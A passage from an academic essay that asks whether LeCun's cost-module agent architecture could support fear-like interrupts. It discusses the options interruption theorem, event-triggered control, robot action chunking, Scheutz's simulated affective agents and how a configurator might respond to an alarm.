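and the agent does what it would have done anyway. Suppose a robot is putting plates away when the room fills with smoke. It plans two seconds ahead, which isn't long enough to reach the door. Putting the next plate on the left shelf would have cost 1 and on the right shelf 1.4, and the smoke raises these figures to 4 and 4.4. The robot uses the left shelf.

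A good critic would prevent this by predicting less trouble for states nearer the door, which would give some plans a lower cost than others. The robot would then leave because leaving had a lower cost, and it would make no difference that 4 was a terrible score. People respond to how bad their options are as well as to which one is best. Someone who sees that all her options are terrible may freeze, panic or look for new ones.

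### Reactions that bypass the cost

LeCun writes that Mode-1 "does not make use of the world model nor of the cost", yet the reactions most like startle usually have to happen in that mode, because planning takes too long. If a box falls towards a robot from a high shelf and the robot jumps out of the way in time, a policy module has moved it. The critic, which LeCun thinks produces fear, may give the state a very high energy, but the agent only stores that number in memory, so the robot would have jumped just as fast with the critic disconnected.

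Earlier scores did help shape the jump through the policy's training, but they also shaped every other habit of the robot. Rolls, whose theory otherwise supports LeCun's view, thinks habits involve little emotion.

A better defence is that startle isn't fear. Frijda and Broekens both distinguish reflexes from emotions, and people on ketamine still blinked at puffs of air although they had largely stopped finding them unpleasant. On this view it doesn't matter that the jump bypasses the cost, as long as the robot is afraid afterwards. But the fear would have no quick way to affect the robot's habits either. A robot can run several policy modules at once, for instance to walk and to balance a tray, and only the configurator adjusts them from moment to moment. However high the energy rises, the robot will keep walking the same way until the configurator changes the policy's settings or a new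 plan takes over. LeCun describes the two modes but doesn't say what would make the agent switch between them.

### The configurator's power over the cost

Frijda's control precedence means that an emotion can override a person's other goals, even ones she wants to keep. In LeCun's design, control runs mostly the other way, because the configurator sets the weights on the cost. For example, the configurator could turn down the weight on the heat term before a robot enters a hot kitchen, whereas Regular Matt could not turn down his fear of the tiger in this way.

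LeCun warns that complex modulation of the intrinsic cost could make the agent's basic drives hard to control, including terms that serve as safety guardrails. He suggests that the configurator should change only the weights of the intrinsic cost, but he would let it adjust the critic much more flexibly. He also thinks that fear comes from the critic, so fear would be one of the agent's states most open to executive control, although it is one of the least open in people.

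People have some control over their fears. A nervous flyer may feel better if she reminds herself how rarely planes crash. So the configurator's control over the cost module is compatible with emotion. The difficulty is that LeCun doesn't describe any control in the other direction. A designer could prevent the configurator from setting the heat weight below 0.5, but the heat term would still be one number in a sum, and would only count for more when the robot compared plans. The configurator receives input from the cost module, as it does from all the others, but LeCun doesn't say what it should do when the energy is high.

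LeCun's later work also separates switching from evaluating. In *Why AI systems don't learn and what to do about it*, Dupoux, LeCun and Malik (2026) propose an agent that can learn by watching or by acting. A controller called System M switches between the two, using signals the agent generates itself.

### Dangers outside the task

The cost module can score only what perception passes on to it, and the configurator primes perception for the task. One of LeCun's examples is looking for something in a cluttered drawer. Suppose a robot is searching such a drawer for a screwdriver, and the drawer also contains a frayed live cable. If perception, primed for tools, gives the drawer the same representation s with the cable as without it, the energy C(s) is the same too, and the robot may reach in even if its critic is excellent.

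People also miss things when they concentrate, but in the experiments on emotion-induced blindness, unpleasant pictures caught viewers' attention even though they were irrelevant to the task. Sloman's attention filter acts on motives that reactive mechanisms have already generated, so the agent has registered a danger before the filter blocks the motive. In LeCun's agent, the filtering comes before any assessment. A sensible designer would probably not let the configurator filter readings of temperature, force and battery charge. That would protect the robot from things that touch it, but less so from an approaching car.

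Training can also remove dangers from the agent's representation of the world. LeCun's proposed world model is a joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA), which predicts an abstract representation of what will happen instead of every detail. Its encoder, the part that turns images into representations, can ignore details that are hard to predict. LeCun's examples of such details are harmless, like ripples on a pond or leaves moving in the wind, but a snake among the leaves may also be hard to predict. He suggests making the system also predict variables that designers know to be relevant.

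Researchers have found gaps of this sort in JEPA world models. *Spectral-Target Physical Latent Structuring for JEPA-Style World Models* (2026) describes "physical representation laziness", in which the encoder leaves out physical information that planning needs, and reports that extra training on physical quantities improves planning. *Frozen in a Frame* (2026) reports a blind spot for velocity, confirms it in officially released models, and fixes it by separating position from motion. An agent that can't tell a moving car from a parked one has no basis for scoring them differently. These defects seem fixable, so they count less against LeCun's claim than the priming, which is part of the design.

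### Emotions of the whole agent

LeCun could reply that he attributes emotions to whole agents, not to cost modules. A robot's fear would then consist of the critic's forecast, the actor's new plan, the stored memory and whatever the agent learns from it.

The reply is fair, so we should look for the four roles in premise 1 across the whole agent. Suppose a dog runs in front of a robot that is carrying plates. The world model predicts a collision, the energy of the current plan rises, and the robot steers round the dog when it next replans. Avoiding the dog now affects its choice of route more than arriving quickly does, which is something like a shift in priorities. But the robot replanned at the usual time, used the same procedure and looked at the same things, and its goal is still to deliver the plates.

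If that is enough for the equivalent of fear, many ordinary machines have it. Oil refineries also use model-predictive control. The controller predicts pressures and temperatures, gives dangerous ones a high cost and changes its plan as new readings come in. LeCun's agent would have a learned critic and fixed costs for its own condition, but a refinery controller can have a penalty for pressure in its own pipes, and a learned forecast would probably just make it a better controller. The defender could consistently accept that refineries have a simple equivalent of fear, but a functional control theorist would have little reason to object to a claim that weak.

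### Costs in existing planners

The planners that researchers have built on these ideas use much simpler costs. The best documented is V-JEPA 2-AC, which controls a robot arm on a table. *V-JEPA 2* (2025) describes how the researchers first trained a model on a large collection of videos, then trained a second model on about 62 hours of robot recordings to predict the results of the arm's actions. To give the robot a task, someone shows it a picture of the desired result. The cost of a sequence of actions a_1, …, a_T is

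$$\mathcal{E}(a_{1:T}) = \lVert P(a_{1:T};\, s_k, z_k) - z_g \rVert_1$$

Here z_k represents the current camera image, s_k is the position of the gripper, and z_g represents the goal picture. P is the world model's prediction of how things will look after the T actions. Each representation consists of 360,448 numbers, and the cost adds up the differences between corresponding numbers in the prediction and the goal. The robot plans like this:

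1. It samples many sequences of actions at random.
2. The world model predicts where each sequence will end, and the cost measures how far that is from the goal.
3. The robot takes the best few sequences and uses their average and spread to sample new ones.
4. After several rounds, it carries out the first action of the average sequence, looks again and starts over.

The robot's planning doesn't use the gradient of the cost, which supported some of the best arguments of LeCun's defender. Only the ranking of the sequences matters, so adding 100 to every score or doubling them all would not change what the robot did. The cost also applies only to the predicted final state, so a path that takes the arm close to a flame has the same cost as one that goes round it if both end in the same predicted state. In one kind of task, the researchers did limit the arm to about 13 centimetres per step, but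 by restricting which actions the robot could sample.

Later planners mostly work the same way. According to *Progress-JEPA* (2026), JEPA planners now usually use the distance between representations as their cost. *Learning Latent Goal Costs for Visual World-Model Planning with an Expanding Curriculum* (2026) starts from a cost that averages the squared differences over 327,680 numbers. *Physically Viable World Models* (2026) notes that V-JEPA 2-AC plans purely from vision, without explicit physical constraints.

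Much of the recent work tries to make the distance a better guide. Hu, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Representation Geometry Matters for Planning with JEPA World Models*, point out that the distance may not reflect how close an outcome is to the goal. When a robot has to move an object, for instance, success depends on the object's position and orientation. Ordinary distance is also the same in both directions, although pushing a cup off a table is much easier than getting it back. *Intrinsic-Energy Joint Embedding Predictive Architectures Induce Quasimetric Spaces* (2026) addresses this with a distance that can differ by direction. The "intrinsic energy" in its title is the least effort needed to get from one state to another, and is unrelated to pain or hunger.

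The closest thing to LeCun's critic is in *Value-guided action planning with JEPA world models* (2026), where researchers train the representations so that the distance between them predicts the cost of reaching the goal. This forecasts only how far the agent has to go. Some existing systems, mentioned in *The SIGReg Objective as Variational Free Energy* (2026), also have a rough counterpart to a fixed drive. They apply a penalty when several predictors disagree about what will happen. The penalty can apply whatever the goal is, and it steers the agent away from situations it doesn't understand. One could compare it to wariness, although it measures the model's uncertainty, not harm to the robot.

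As the papers describe them, none of these costs has a term for the robot's strain, temperature or battery, so none is an intrinsic cost in LeCun's sense. Critics have complained that he never says exactly what the intrinsic cost should compute, and for terms like empathy nobody seems to know. A battery term would be easy to write. It is probably missing because researchers are still working on the world models, and because a tabletop arm plugged into the wall doesn't need one.

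*Inferring Affective Consciousness in an Artificial Agent* (2026), from a different line of research, describes a program that does have needs. Its decisions depend mainly on which need it puts first as its opportunities change. Its designers oppose merging needs into a single score too early, because an agent has to meet each of them separately. In LeCun's sum, a battery score of 0.9 and a pleasure score of −0.9 cancel out, so the cost module could output an energy of 0 for a robot that is in good company but nearly out of power. The designers agree that an agent needs one criterion for choosing what to do, but they calculate it from a model that keeps the needs separate. Their program shows that an agent can set priorities among its needs without a separate alarm.

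*JEPA-Shield* (2026) adds a separate safety check to a JEPA world model without changing the model itself. Additional models estimate where the unsafe areas are and how things will move relative to the robot. A shield then tests each proposed path against physical limits, allowing for prediction errors, and checks the final choice again before the robot moves. The shield can reject a path outright, whereas in a weighted sum a good enough score on other terms can always make up for danger. But it checks plans before the robot carries them out, and it doesn't give the robot a new goal.

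*Towards Safe World Models* (2026), a survey, recommends that planners keep reward, safety cost and constraints apart. In the usual formulation, the agent looks for the highest expected reward J_r that keeps the expected safety cost J_c within a budget d:

$$\max J_r \quad \text{subject to} \quad J_c \le d$$

It also recommends that researchers report what their planner does when no plan meets the constraint. LeCun's planner would need no special rule for that case, because some plan always has the lowest cost, and the robot would begin that plan however bad it was.

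## Building an interrupt out of evaluations

LeCun describes nothing that would make his agent abandon a plan halfway because it was going badly. But the agent already computes most of what it would need for this. It scores the state it is in, predicts the scores of later states and stores both. Perhaps a designer could add a simple rule that compares these scores and stops the current behaviour when the state is worse than predicted.

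### When stopping pays

A rule of this kind can't make an agent worse off if the agent's evaluations are accurate. Sutton, Precup and Singh (1999) proved this for reinforcement learners that choose among "options", which are behaviours that last for several steps, such as walking to the lift. An option is defined by where the agent can start it, how the agent picks each action during it, and when it ends.

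Suppose an agent chooses its options by a policy μ and is partway through option o when it reaches state s. It can compare two values. Q(s, o) is the total reward it can expect if it finishes o and then goes back to choosing by μ. V(s) is what it can expect if it drops o now and chooses afresh by μ. The rule is

$$\text{stop } o \text{ in } s \quad \text{when} \quad Q^{\mu}(s,o) < V^{\mu}(s)$$

If μ′ is the same policy with this rule added, the interruption theorem states that

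$$V^{\mu'}(s) \ge V^{\mu}(s) \quad \text{for every state } s$$

The new value is strictly higher wherever the agent has some chance of meeting an interruption.

The proof begins with an agent that applies the rule only to its first option and then behaves as before. If the rule never applies, the agent does what it would have done anyway. If it applies, the agent swaps a future worth Q for one worth V, which is higher, so using the rule once can't lower the expected total. The same reasoning holds for every later option.

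For example, a delivery robot sets off for the lift. The lift is free 80% of the time, and the trip is then worth 8. The rest of the time there is a long queue, and waiting is worth 2 while turning back to take the ramp is worth 5. Always finishing what it has started gives the robot an expected value of 0.8 × 8 + 0.2 × 2 = 6.8. Applying the rule gives it 0.8 × 8 + 0.2 × 5 = 7.4.

Sutton and colleagues showed the gain from interruption in two small simulations. In the first, an agent had to cross an open space quickly using seven controllers, each leading straight to one landmark. Going all the way to each landmark before switching took 600 steps. When the agent could switch to another landmark as soon as doing so was better, it cut the corners and took 474. The best possible route took 425. In the second, one controller brought a mass to a complete stop halfway to its destination, and another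 took it the rest of the way. The trip took over 200 steps, but only 121 when the second controller could take over before the first had finished braking.

These interruptions are sensible but don't look emotional, because the agent keeps the same aim throughout and changes only its means. Simon wanted interruptions to replace one goal with another, so a robot that turns back from a queue is at best a marginal case for him.

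The theorem also depends on the values being right. If the ramp is worth only 1 because someone has blocked it, a robot that still believes it is worth 5 will turn back from the queue and can expect only 6.6, less than without the rule. The theorem also assumes that the comparison takes no computation. Sutton and colleagues point out that checking for a better option usually takes far less computation than planning. An agent could even check at every step and never follow an option for longer than one step, which they compare to polling. The options would still be useful because they can make the values much quicker to find.

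Others have applied the idea more widely. In *Improved Switching among Temporally Abstract Actions*, Sutton, Singh and colleagues were thinking of robots that already have controllers for subtasks and need to switch among them well. *Average-Reward Learning and Planning with Options* (2021) extends interruption to agents that maximise their average reward.

In the lift example, the interrupt comes from the rule that uses the values. Two robots could both assign 2 to waiting and 5 to the ramp, but if only one has the rule, only that one turns round, and the other stays in the queue.

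An evaluative theorist can answer that the rule is one line of code and that almost all the work went into the values. That is true, so a cost module may need only a small addition before an agent can interrupt itself, but the agent can't do so until someone makes that addition.

The comparison would also be harder for LeCun's agent than for the delivery robot, because LeCun's agent has no stored values for its alternatives. It could recompute the cost of the rest of its current plan with a single run of the world model, but to learn whether a better plan exists it would have to search for one, which is already replanning. So it needs a way to tell, with less computation, whether replanning is worthwhile.

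### A fire in the corridor

Suppose a robot is driving down a corridor and each planning pass takes 0.4 seconds. A pass starts at time 0. At 0.2 seconds a fire breaks out in the robot's path, and the robot will reach the fire at 1.2 seconds. Each pass uses what the robot perceived when the pass began, so the pass under way can't take the fire into account.

| Arrangement | Registers the fire | Responds | Share of time spent planning |
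|---|---|---|---|
| Replan every 2 s | 2.0 s | 2.4 s, too late | 20% |
| Replan every 0.4 s | 0.4 s | 0.8 s, in time | 100% |
| Replan every 2 s, and check a heat sensor every 0.05 s | By 0.25 s | Stops at about 0.25 s | 20%, plus an extra pass after an alarm |

Constant replanning saves the robot but leaves the planner no time for anything else, such as working out the afternoon's deliveries. The monitor is quicker and takes up almost none of the planner's time. When it goes off at 0.25 seconds, the robot should also abandon its current planning pass, since the result would be out of date. This is an interrupt in Simon's sense, because it suspends a process that did not call it. The monitor only polls a sensor, which Simon allowed.

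A designer could choose an interval between these extremes, as long as the interval plus the 0.4 seconds of planning is shorter than the warning the robot gets. With one second of warning, any interval under 0.6 seconds is safe, but the planner is busy more than two thirds of the time. With only 0.7 seconds of warning, no schedule is safe, since even constant replanning can take 0.8 seconds to respond. The monitor would still work if the robot could brake quickly.

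The cost module could supply the monitor's input. Computing LeCun's intrinsic cost once takes much less work than planning, so an agent could compute it for every new percept and stop what it was doing whenever the cost passed a threshold. The designer would have to add only the threshold and a connection to the motors and the planner. Perception would have to be fast enough, and it would have to represent the fire even when the task had nothing to do with heat.

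### Which number the monitor should read

LeCun's configurator can change the weight on each term of the intrinsic cost, so the monitor's behaviour depends on whether it reads a term before or after weighting. Suppose the heat term gives the fire a score of 30, and the configurator has set the weight on heat to 0.1, perhaps because the robot has just been working in a hot kitchen. The fire then adds 0.1 × 30 = 3 to the cost of driving straight on, while a detour would add 5. The planner therefore selects the route through the fire, as it would at any weight below 5/30, or about 0.17.

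A monitor that compares the raw score with a threshold of 20 still goes off. If it used the weighted score of 3 instead, it would stay silent, and both of the robot's mechanisms would fail for the same reason. If the configurator can change only the weights of LeCun's fixed cost terms, the raw scores are a natural input for an alarm, because nothing the agent learns or sets for a task can reduce them.

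This arrangement gives the heat term two scores. The weighted score determines how much the fire counts in choosing a plan, and the raw score determines whether it gets attention. The two can diverge, much as importance and insistence can.

Raw scores have a drawback, though, because the configurator may have had a good reason to turn the heat weight down. A robot that takes trays out of an oven would set off its own alarm at every tray, and its owner would soon want to raise the threshold. Letting the configurator adjust the threshold solves that problem but gives up some of the alarm's independence. A reasonable compromise might be to let the configurator raise the threshold only up to a limit, such as 40.

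### How often to think again

Computer scientists first studied a version of this problem in agents that had to decide when to reconsider their plans. *Introducing the Tileworld* (Pollack and Ringuette, 1990) describes a simulated robot in a grid world that changes unpredictably while the robot thinks and acts. The robot earns points by filling holes, which appear and disappear, and the experimenter can adjust both the robot and the world. Pollack and Ringuette hypothesized that an agent's best strategy for managing its own reasoning depends largely on its environment.

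Kinny and Georgeff (1991), in *Commitment and Effectiveness of Situated Agents*, tested this in a simplified Tileworld where the agent only had to reach the holes. A "bold" agent finished its plan before reconsidering, while a "cautious" one reconsidered at every opportunity. They measured effectiveness as the share of available points an agent won. Broadly, bold agents did better when the world changed slowly, because they wasted little time thinking, and cautious agents did better when it changed fast, because they noticed sooner that a hole had disappeared. Agents could do better still by committing to a plan but reconsidering it when certain things happened, such as the disappearance of the hole they were heading for.

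A simple model shows why. Suppose the robot can't act while it plans, a planning pass takes p seconds, and the robot replans every Δ seconds. Events that ruin its plan happen at a rate λ, and on average the robot carries on with a ruined plan for half an interval before it finds out. The share of its time that it wastes is then roughly

$$W = \frac{p}{\Delta} + \frac{\lambda\Delta}{2}, \qquad \text{which is smallest when } \Delta = \sqrt{\frac{2p}{\lambda}}$$

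If p is 0.4 seconds and one such event happens every 20 seconds, the best interval is 4 seconds and the robot wastes about 20 per cent of its time. If the events happen every 5 seconds, the best interval is 2 seconds and the robot wastes about 40 per cent. A robot that replans only when a monitor detects such an event wastes only the planning time, which is 2 per cent when events happen every 20 seconds and 8 per cent when they happen every 5 seconds.

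The comparison favors the monitor because the model assumes that it uses no resources and never misses an event. In practice, a monitor detects only the events its designer specified. A robot that reconsiders only when its hole disappears may walk past a nearer hole that has just opened, which a cautious agent would have found at its next step.

Control engineers use the same idea in event-triggered model-predictive control. An ordinary model-predictive controller replans on a fixed schedule. An event-triggered one keeps the prediction it made when it last planned, and goes on carrying out that plan until reality departs from the prediction by more than a set amount:

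$$\lVert s[t] - \hat{s}[t] \rVert > \varepsilon$$

Here s[t] is the measured state, ŝ[t] is the predicted one and ε is the tolerance. With a tolerance of 5 centimetres, a robot that expects to be 50 centimetres along the corridor carries on if it is at 53 and replans if it is at 56. Engineers do this mainly to save computation, and they usually make the controller replan after a certain time even if nothing has gone wrong.

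This trigger responds to surprise and ignores whether the surprise is good or bad. It would fire if a door that the robot expected to find shut turned out to be open. A designer who wanted something more like an alarm could compare costs instead, and replan when

$$C(s[t]) - C(\hat{s}[t]) > \theta$$

where θ is another tolerance. If LeCun's agent predicted an energy of 1 for this moment and measures 4, a tolerance of 2 would make it replan. The agent already computes both costs in the course of planning. It is hard to think of a smaller addition that would let LeCun's agent interrupt its own plan because things had gone worse than expected. It is also close to Broekens's idea of distress, with the difference that here the error does something as soon as it occurs.

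But this version uses the weighted total, so it can miss what the raw heat score would catch. With a tolerance of 5, the fire's 3 points would not trigger an interrupt. It can also miss a danger that was in the plan from the start. If the world model predicted the fire and the planner chose to drive through it, the measured cost matches the prediction and no interrupt is triggered.

### Robots that commit to chunks of actions

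Robot designers have recently met the same problem in a different form. Many current robot policies, particularly the large ones that learn from human demonstrations, output a whole sequence of movements at a time, called a chunk. Designers use chunks because large networks are often too slow to run for every motor command, and because a policy that makes fewer separate decisions has fewer chances to drift away from what the demonstrators did. But while the robot carries out a chunk, it doesn't respond to what it sees.

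For example, if a policy outputs 50 commands at a time and the robot carries out 50 a second, the robot is committed to each chunk for a full second. If the policy takes 0.1 seconds to compute a chunk, and something happens just after the robot has looked, the robot may not respond for 1.1 seconds. That is too slow for the fire, where it has to respond within 1 second. If the robot carries out only the first 25 commands before switching to a new chunk, the worst case falls to 0.6 seconds, but the network has to run twice as often.

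The simplest way to make such a robot more reactive is to carry out only part of each chunk. Another is to compute the next chunk while the robot is still carrying out the present one, so that it never has to pause. Some systems also average the overlapping parts of successive chunks to smooth the movement. These methods all amount to looking more often, and looking too often causes trouble. If the demonstrators sometimes passed a post on the left and sometimes on the right, a policy that plans afresh several times a second may keep switching sides, and averaging a chunk that goes left with one that goes right can send the robot into the post.

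Other methods come closer to an interrupt. A small, fast controller can correct the chunk while it runs, using touch or force readings that the main network is too slow to process. A robot can also cut a chunk short when a new prediction differs from what remains of the old one, or when the policy's uncertainty is high. But these signals don't measure danger, because the policy may have little uncertainty about its next movements while someone's hand is in the way.

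A chunk is in effect an option. Its movements depend on what the robot saw when the chunk began, but the interruption theorem still covers it, because Sutton and colleagues proved the theorem for options that depend on their own history. But the interruption rule compares values, and a policy that only imitates people has none. In LeCun's terms it is a Mode-1 policy, which acts without consulting the cost. A cost module could help here by giving the robot a reason to drop a chunk, which the policy itself doesn't supply.

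### Simulated agents with alarms

The computer scientist Matthias Scheutz, who co-wrote *The Architectural Basis of Affective States and Processes* with Sloman and Chrisley, tested whether alarms help agents survive. He and Sloman had already found, in *Affect and Agent Control*, that simple affective states such as hunger could control an agent well and were likely to evolve in certain competitive environments. Hunger in these agents works much like a battery term in LeCun's cost, since it measures the gap between actual and desired energy levels and makes food more attractive as the gap widens.

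In *The Evolution of Simple Affective States in Multi-Agent Environments*, Scheutz added an alarm to simulated agents that moved about a plane looking for food and water, and died if they ran out of either or collided with something. Each kind of object attracted or repelled an agent, and the sum of these forces set its direction. When a touch sensor detected an impending collision, it triggered a reflex that moved the agent away. The alarm also fed a small neural network that could change the strength of the attractions and repulsions. A single alarm had little effect, but several in quick succession built up activity in the network, which then faded gradually.

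The effect of this activity depended on two weights, one for obstacles and one for other agents, which could change slightly from parent to offspring. If a weight became strongly negative, frequent alarms made the agent keep its distance, a state Scheutz called "fear-like". If a weight became strongly positive, alarms made it press on towards whatever had caused them, which he called "anger-like". He placed 20 agents, with both weights at zero, among 30 obstacles and ran the simulation for 100,000 cycles, or 400 to 500 generations. In 8 of 20 runs, some agents survived to the end. The largest surviving group had 23 agents, with fear-like weights for both obstacles and other agents.

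Scheutz concluded that such states are likely to evolve, but the evidence is mixed. Two of the eight surviving groups had neither state to a significant degree, and three had an anger-like weight for something. In runs without mutation, agents with no changing internal states had survivors only about 1 time in 20. But the agents in the main experiment also had hunger and thirst, so the difference can't all be due to the alarms. In a later survey, *Architectural Roles of Affect and How to Evaluate Them in Artificial Agents*, Scheutz makes a narrower claim, describing the 2001 result as showing that fear-like but not anger-like states are likely to evolve.

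Scheutz (2004), in *How to Determine the Utility of Emotions*, made a more direct comparison between agents with a circuit that raised their readiness to fight when they bumped into others and agents without one. He varied how strongly water and other agents attracted them, and averaged the number of survivors after 10,000 cycles over 40 runs. At their best setting, more of the agents with the circuit survived than of the others, but only with p < 0.09, which misses the usual standard of 0.05. Since he chose the best point from a grid of settings, even that figure is probably too favourable.

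Scheutz's stronger argument concerns cost. He proposes dividing an agent's performance by the cost of running the mechanisms that produce it. In several foraging and survival tasks, simple affective agents did much better by this measure than agents that planned routes. This fits the fire example, where a monitor that needed little computation did a job that would otherwise have required constant planning. But better information can beat a crude disposition if keeping it takes little enough computation. Scheutz also reports that in conflicts over food, agents that used a tally of their past wins and losses to decide who should give way outlived agents with fixed tendencies to seek or avoid conflict, at every setting he tried.

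In the same survey he describes a robot whose recent failures change how it evaluates its options. Negative affect N starts at 0. Each failure raises it by a fixed fraction of the distance left to 1, and it fades with time. The robot then judges an action by

$$u = (1 + P^2 - N^2)\,p\,b - c$$

where P is positive affect, p is the probability that the action works, b is the benefit if it does and c is the cost of trying. Suppose the robot is asking for directions in a noisy room, with p at 0.8, b at 10 and c at 5. At first, asking is worth 3. If each failure raises N by 0.3 of the remaining distance, asking is worth about 2.3 after one failure, 0.9 after two and −0.5 after three, so the robot gives up. With a fraction of 0.05 it would ask 19 times before it gave up.

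This interruption is built from evaluations, and it outlasts the events that caused it, so the robot will be slower to ask again if it meets someone else soon afterwards. Unrelated events, such as dropping a cup, also raise N and make the robot give up on getting directions sooner. Scheutz notes that people's moods work the same way, and he recommends the method only where better estimates aren't available.

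*Improving Situated Agents Adaptability Using Interruption Theory of Emotions* (2008) presents a model of anger and fear based on the interruption theory, meant to help simulated agents adapt. Scheutz's survey lists fast alarms that interrupt other processes as one of twelve possible roles for affect in an artificial agent, alongside learning, managing goals and controlling attention. He observed in 2011 that researchers had done surprisingly little on the roles that connect affect with planning and reasoning, and his own foraging agents mostly had no plans that an emotion could interrupt.

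### Is a smoke detector afraid?

The monitor in the corridor compares a heat score with 20 and stops the robot. A smoke detector wired to a brake could also stop it. Factory robots have had emergency stops for decades, and we don't describe them as frightened. One might conclude that if interruption takes only this much, it can't be what makes a state fear.

The simplicity of the trigger is a weak reason for this. A functional control theory identifies an emotion by its effects, and a simple trigger can have large effects in a complicated agent. People also startle at simple signals like a loud bang. Scheutz argues that a fear state needs no representation of anything, and that a feedback controller is enough if it tracks how often dangerous things have appeared and makes the agent more alert and more inclined to avoid them.

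However, Scheutz's controller makes his agents keep their distance for a while after several alarms, even when nothing is near them. The monitor has no such lasting effect. It stops the robot in the corridor while the heat score is above 20, and if someone puts the fire out, the robot drives on at once, no more watchful than before. Frijda's control precedence requires safety to keep its priority over other goals, and the modes of Oatley and Johnson-Laird and the alarms of Sloman also change more of the agent than its movement, so on all these accounts the stop is at most the beginning of fear.

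Stopping the robot without changing its priorities can also leave it stuck. Suppose nobody puts the fire out. The monitor stops the robot, and the planner starts a new pass with the weight on heat still at 0.1. Driving through the fire still costs 3 and the detour still costs 5, so the planner returns the same plan. The robot moves forward, the monitor stops it again, and this repeats until the battery runs down. The monitor works correctly each time, but the robot will take the detour only if something also raises the weight on heat.

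## Whether a configurator could supply the missing roles

The robot that keeps driving at the fire needs a higher weight on heat, and in LeCun's design the configurator sets that weight. The configurator can also change what the robot looks for and what it is trying to achieve, so it is the obvious candidate for the roles that the cost module lacks.

### What the configurator can change

LeCun argues for a configurator because an agent can use the same circuits for many tasks, one after another, and because most of what it knows about a place is useful for every task there. A robot that has learned how cups, taps and wet floors behave could use the same world model for cooking and cleaning, with the configurator adjusting a small part of it for each task.

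The configurator takes input from all the other modules and can change them in several ways:

- In the cost module, it sets the weights on the intrinsic cost terms. It can change the critic more freely, for example by making it measure how far the world is from some condition, such as a nut being on a screw.
- In perception, it can adjust the early layers of a vision network to find simple patterns quickly, or later layers to check how objects are related.
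- In the world model, it can route signals along different paths. LeCun expects parts of the model to be transformers, networks that process a set of items, called tokens, by letting each one draw information from the others. The configurator can add tokens of its own, which change how the rest interact.
- In the actor, it adjusts the policy modules that produce quick reactions.

The configurator might also influence what the agent expects. The world model can predict several futures by trying different values for things the agent doesn't know, such as whether a door is locked. LeCun suggests that the configurator might help determine which values are likely, so it could make the agent imagine more futures in which the door is locked.

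LeCun thinks the configurator's most important function may be to set subgoals and configure the cost for them. But he leaves "open for future investigation" how it could learn to find those subgoals. He explains how to train the critic and the policy modules but gives no training procedure for the configurator, which he calls the "most mysterious" module.

### An alarm in a flooded archive

Suppose a robot is shelving books in a basement archive when a pipe bursts and water spreads towards it. One of its intrinsic cost terms scores electrical danger, and the configurator has set the weight on that term to 0.2 because the archive is normally dry. A designer could have the configurator respond like this:

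1. A monitor sees the raw electrical score pass a threshold and alerts the configurator. This is Simon's noticing program.
2. The configurator stores the current task, subgoal and weights in short-term memory. This meets Simon's second requirement.
3. It raises the electrical weight from 0.2 to 2, which shifts the robot's priorities.
4. It gives the critic a new subgoal. The critic had been measuring how far each book was from its place, and now measures how far the robot is from the stairs. Frijda would recognise this as the aim that distinguishes fear from other kinds of readiness.
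5. It primes perception to pick out water, cables and exits instead of the labels on books. This captures attention, and also fits Cosmides and Tooby's account of how the surroundings look to someone who thinks something is stalking them.
6. It shortens the planning horizon from 20 steps to 5, which corresponds to a lower resolution in the Psi theory.
7. It adjusts the policy modules so that the robot lifts its feet higher and lets go of books more readily. Frijda's theory would count this as preparation for action.
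8. It keeps these settings for a while after the score falls, then retrieves the old task and resumes or abandons it. Control precedence requires this sort of persistence.

The third step changes which plan is cheapest. Suppose staying to shelve books gives an electrical score of 5 and a cost of 1 for unfinished work, while going upstairs gives an electrical score of 1 and a cost of 3 for unfinished work. If u is the weight on electrical danger, the robot should leave when

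$$5u + 1 > u + 3, \quad \text{that is, when } u > 0.5$$

With u at 0.2, staying has a cost of 2 and leaving has a cost of 3.2, so the robot stays. With u at 2, staying has a cost of 11 and leaving has a cost of 5, so it leaves.

The sixth step saves time because a planner that tries a fixed number of plans makes a quarter as many predictions when it looks 5 steps ahead instead of 20. But the robot may not foresee that the nearest exit leads to a locked gate, so the critic has to be good enough to make up for the shorter horizon.

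The configurator could also make the robot more cautious. In LeCun's design, the planner can minimise a combination of a plan's average cost and the variance of that cost, a measure of how widely the possible costs differ. Suppose one route upstairs always costs 3, and another costs either 0.8 or 4.8 with equal probability. The second has an average of 2.8 and a variance of 4, so a robot that considers only averages takes it. If the planner adds a tenth of the variance, the second route's total rises to 3.2 and the robot takes the first. By increasing the weight on variance, the configurator would give the robot a counterpart of anxious caution without changing what it finds bad.

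LeCun's paper describes the means for most of these steps. He doesn't mention the planning horizon, but the configurator does set up the actor. He also describes a memory for states and their costs, which a designer could probably extend to hold suspended tasks. But the paper has no counterpart to the first step, and nothing in it makes the configurator keep the settings for as long as the eighth step requires.

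### Who tells the configurator

Both LeCun and Meta AI describe the configurator as preparing the other modules for a given task, but nobody has given the robot in the flooded archive the task of escaping. The configurator already receives the cost module's output, but an alarm still needs a rule for using that output.

Perhaps the configurator would learn such a rule. If it received the electrical score as an input and its training rewarded it for keeping the robot's long-run discomfort low, learning to change the settings when the score rises suddenly would help it earn that reward. This seems to be the best argument for the word "inevitably" in LeCun's claim, since any well-trained agent of this type would then develop alarms. But the argument depends on what happens in training, and a robot that had only worked in a quiet, dry archive would have learned nothing about floods.

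Dupoux and colleagues have since proposed a way to train System M, their controller for switching between ways of learning. They compare this switching to the behavior of a toddler with a new toy, who may explore it at random, copy another child, follow an adult's instructions, or stop and daydream about it. Like an alarm, System M responds to signals from inside the agent.

They suggest training on two levels, inspired by evolution. Each agent learns from its own experience, while a slower outer process adjusts the controller and the agents' initial state. An outer process that favoured agents that survived in a dangerous world might well produce alarms, though Scheutz's simulations suggest the result would vary. A designer would also have to extend System M to handle switching between tasks.

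### Interrupting the manager

In Simon's theory, emotion interrupts the program that manages the hierarchy of goals. In LeCun's agent, that program is the configurator, because it sets the subgoals. An emotion should therefore interrupt the configurator, and it is odd to expect the configurator to do the interrupting as well.

The practical problem is delay. Suppose the configurator spends three seconds working out the order in which to shelve 200 books. If it reads no other inputs until it has finished, it could receive the monitor's signal up to three seconds late. Operating systems solve a similar problem by letting urgent signals suspend the scheduler, the program that decides which task runs next. The configurator could likewise have a slow part that works out subgoals and a small, fast part that can suspend the slow one. Oatley and Johnson-Laird's simple signal, which reaches every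 processor without interpretation, would suit the fast part.

The theoretical problem is harder to solve. If the configurator receives the monitor's signal, considers it, and decides on the eight steps above because they are the best response, the robot leaves the archive quickly and sensibly. But Twin Matt, the marine in Scarantino's example, deals with the tiger in the same way, without being afraid. Regular Matt is afraid, and his fear also affects his self-control.

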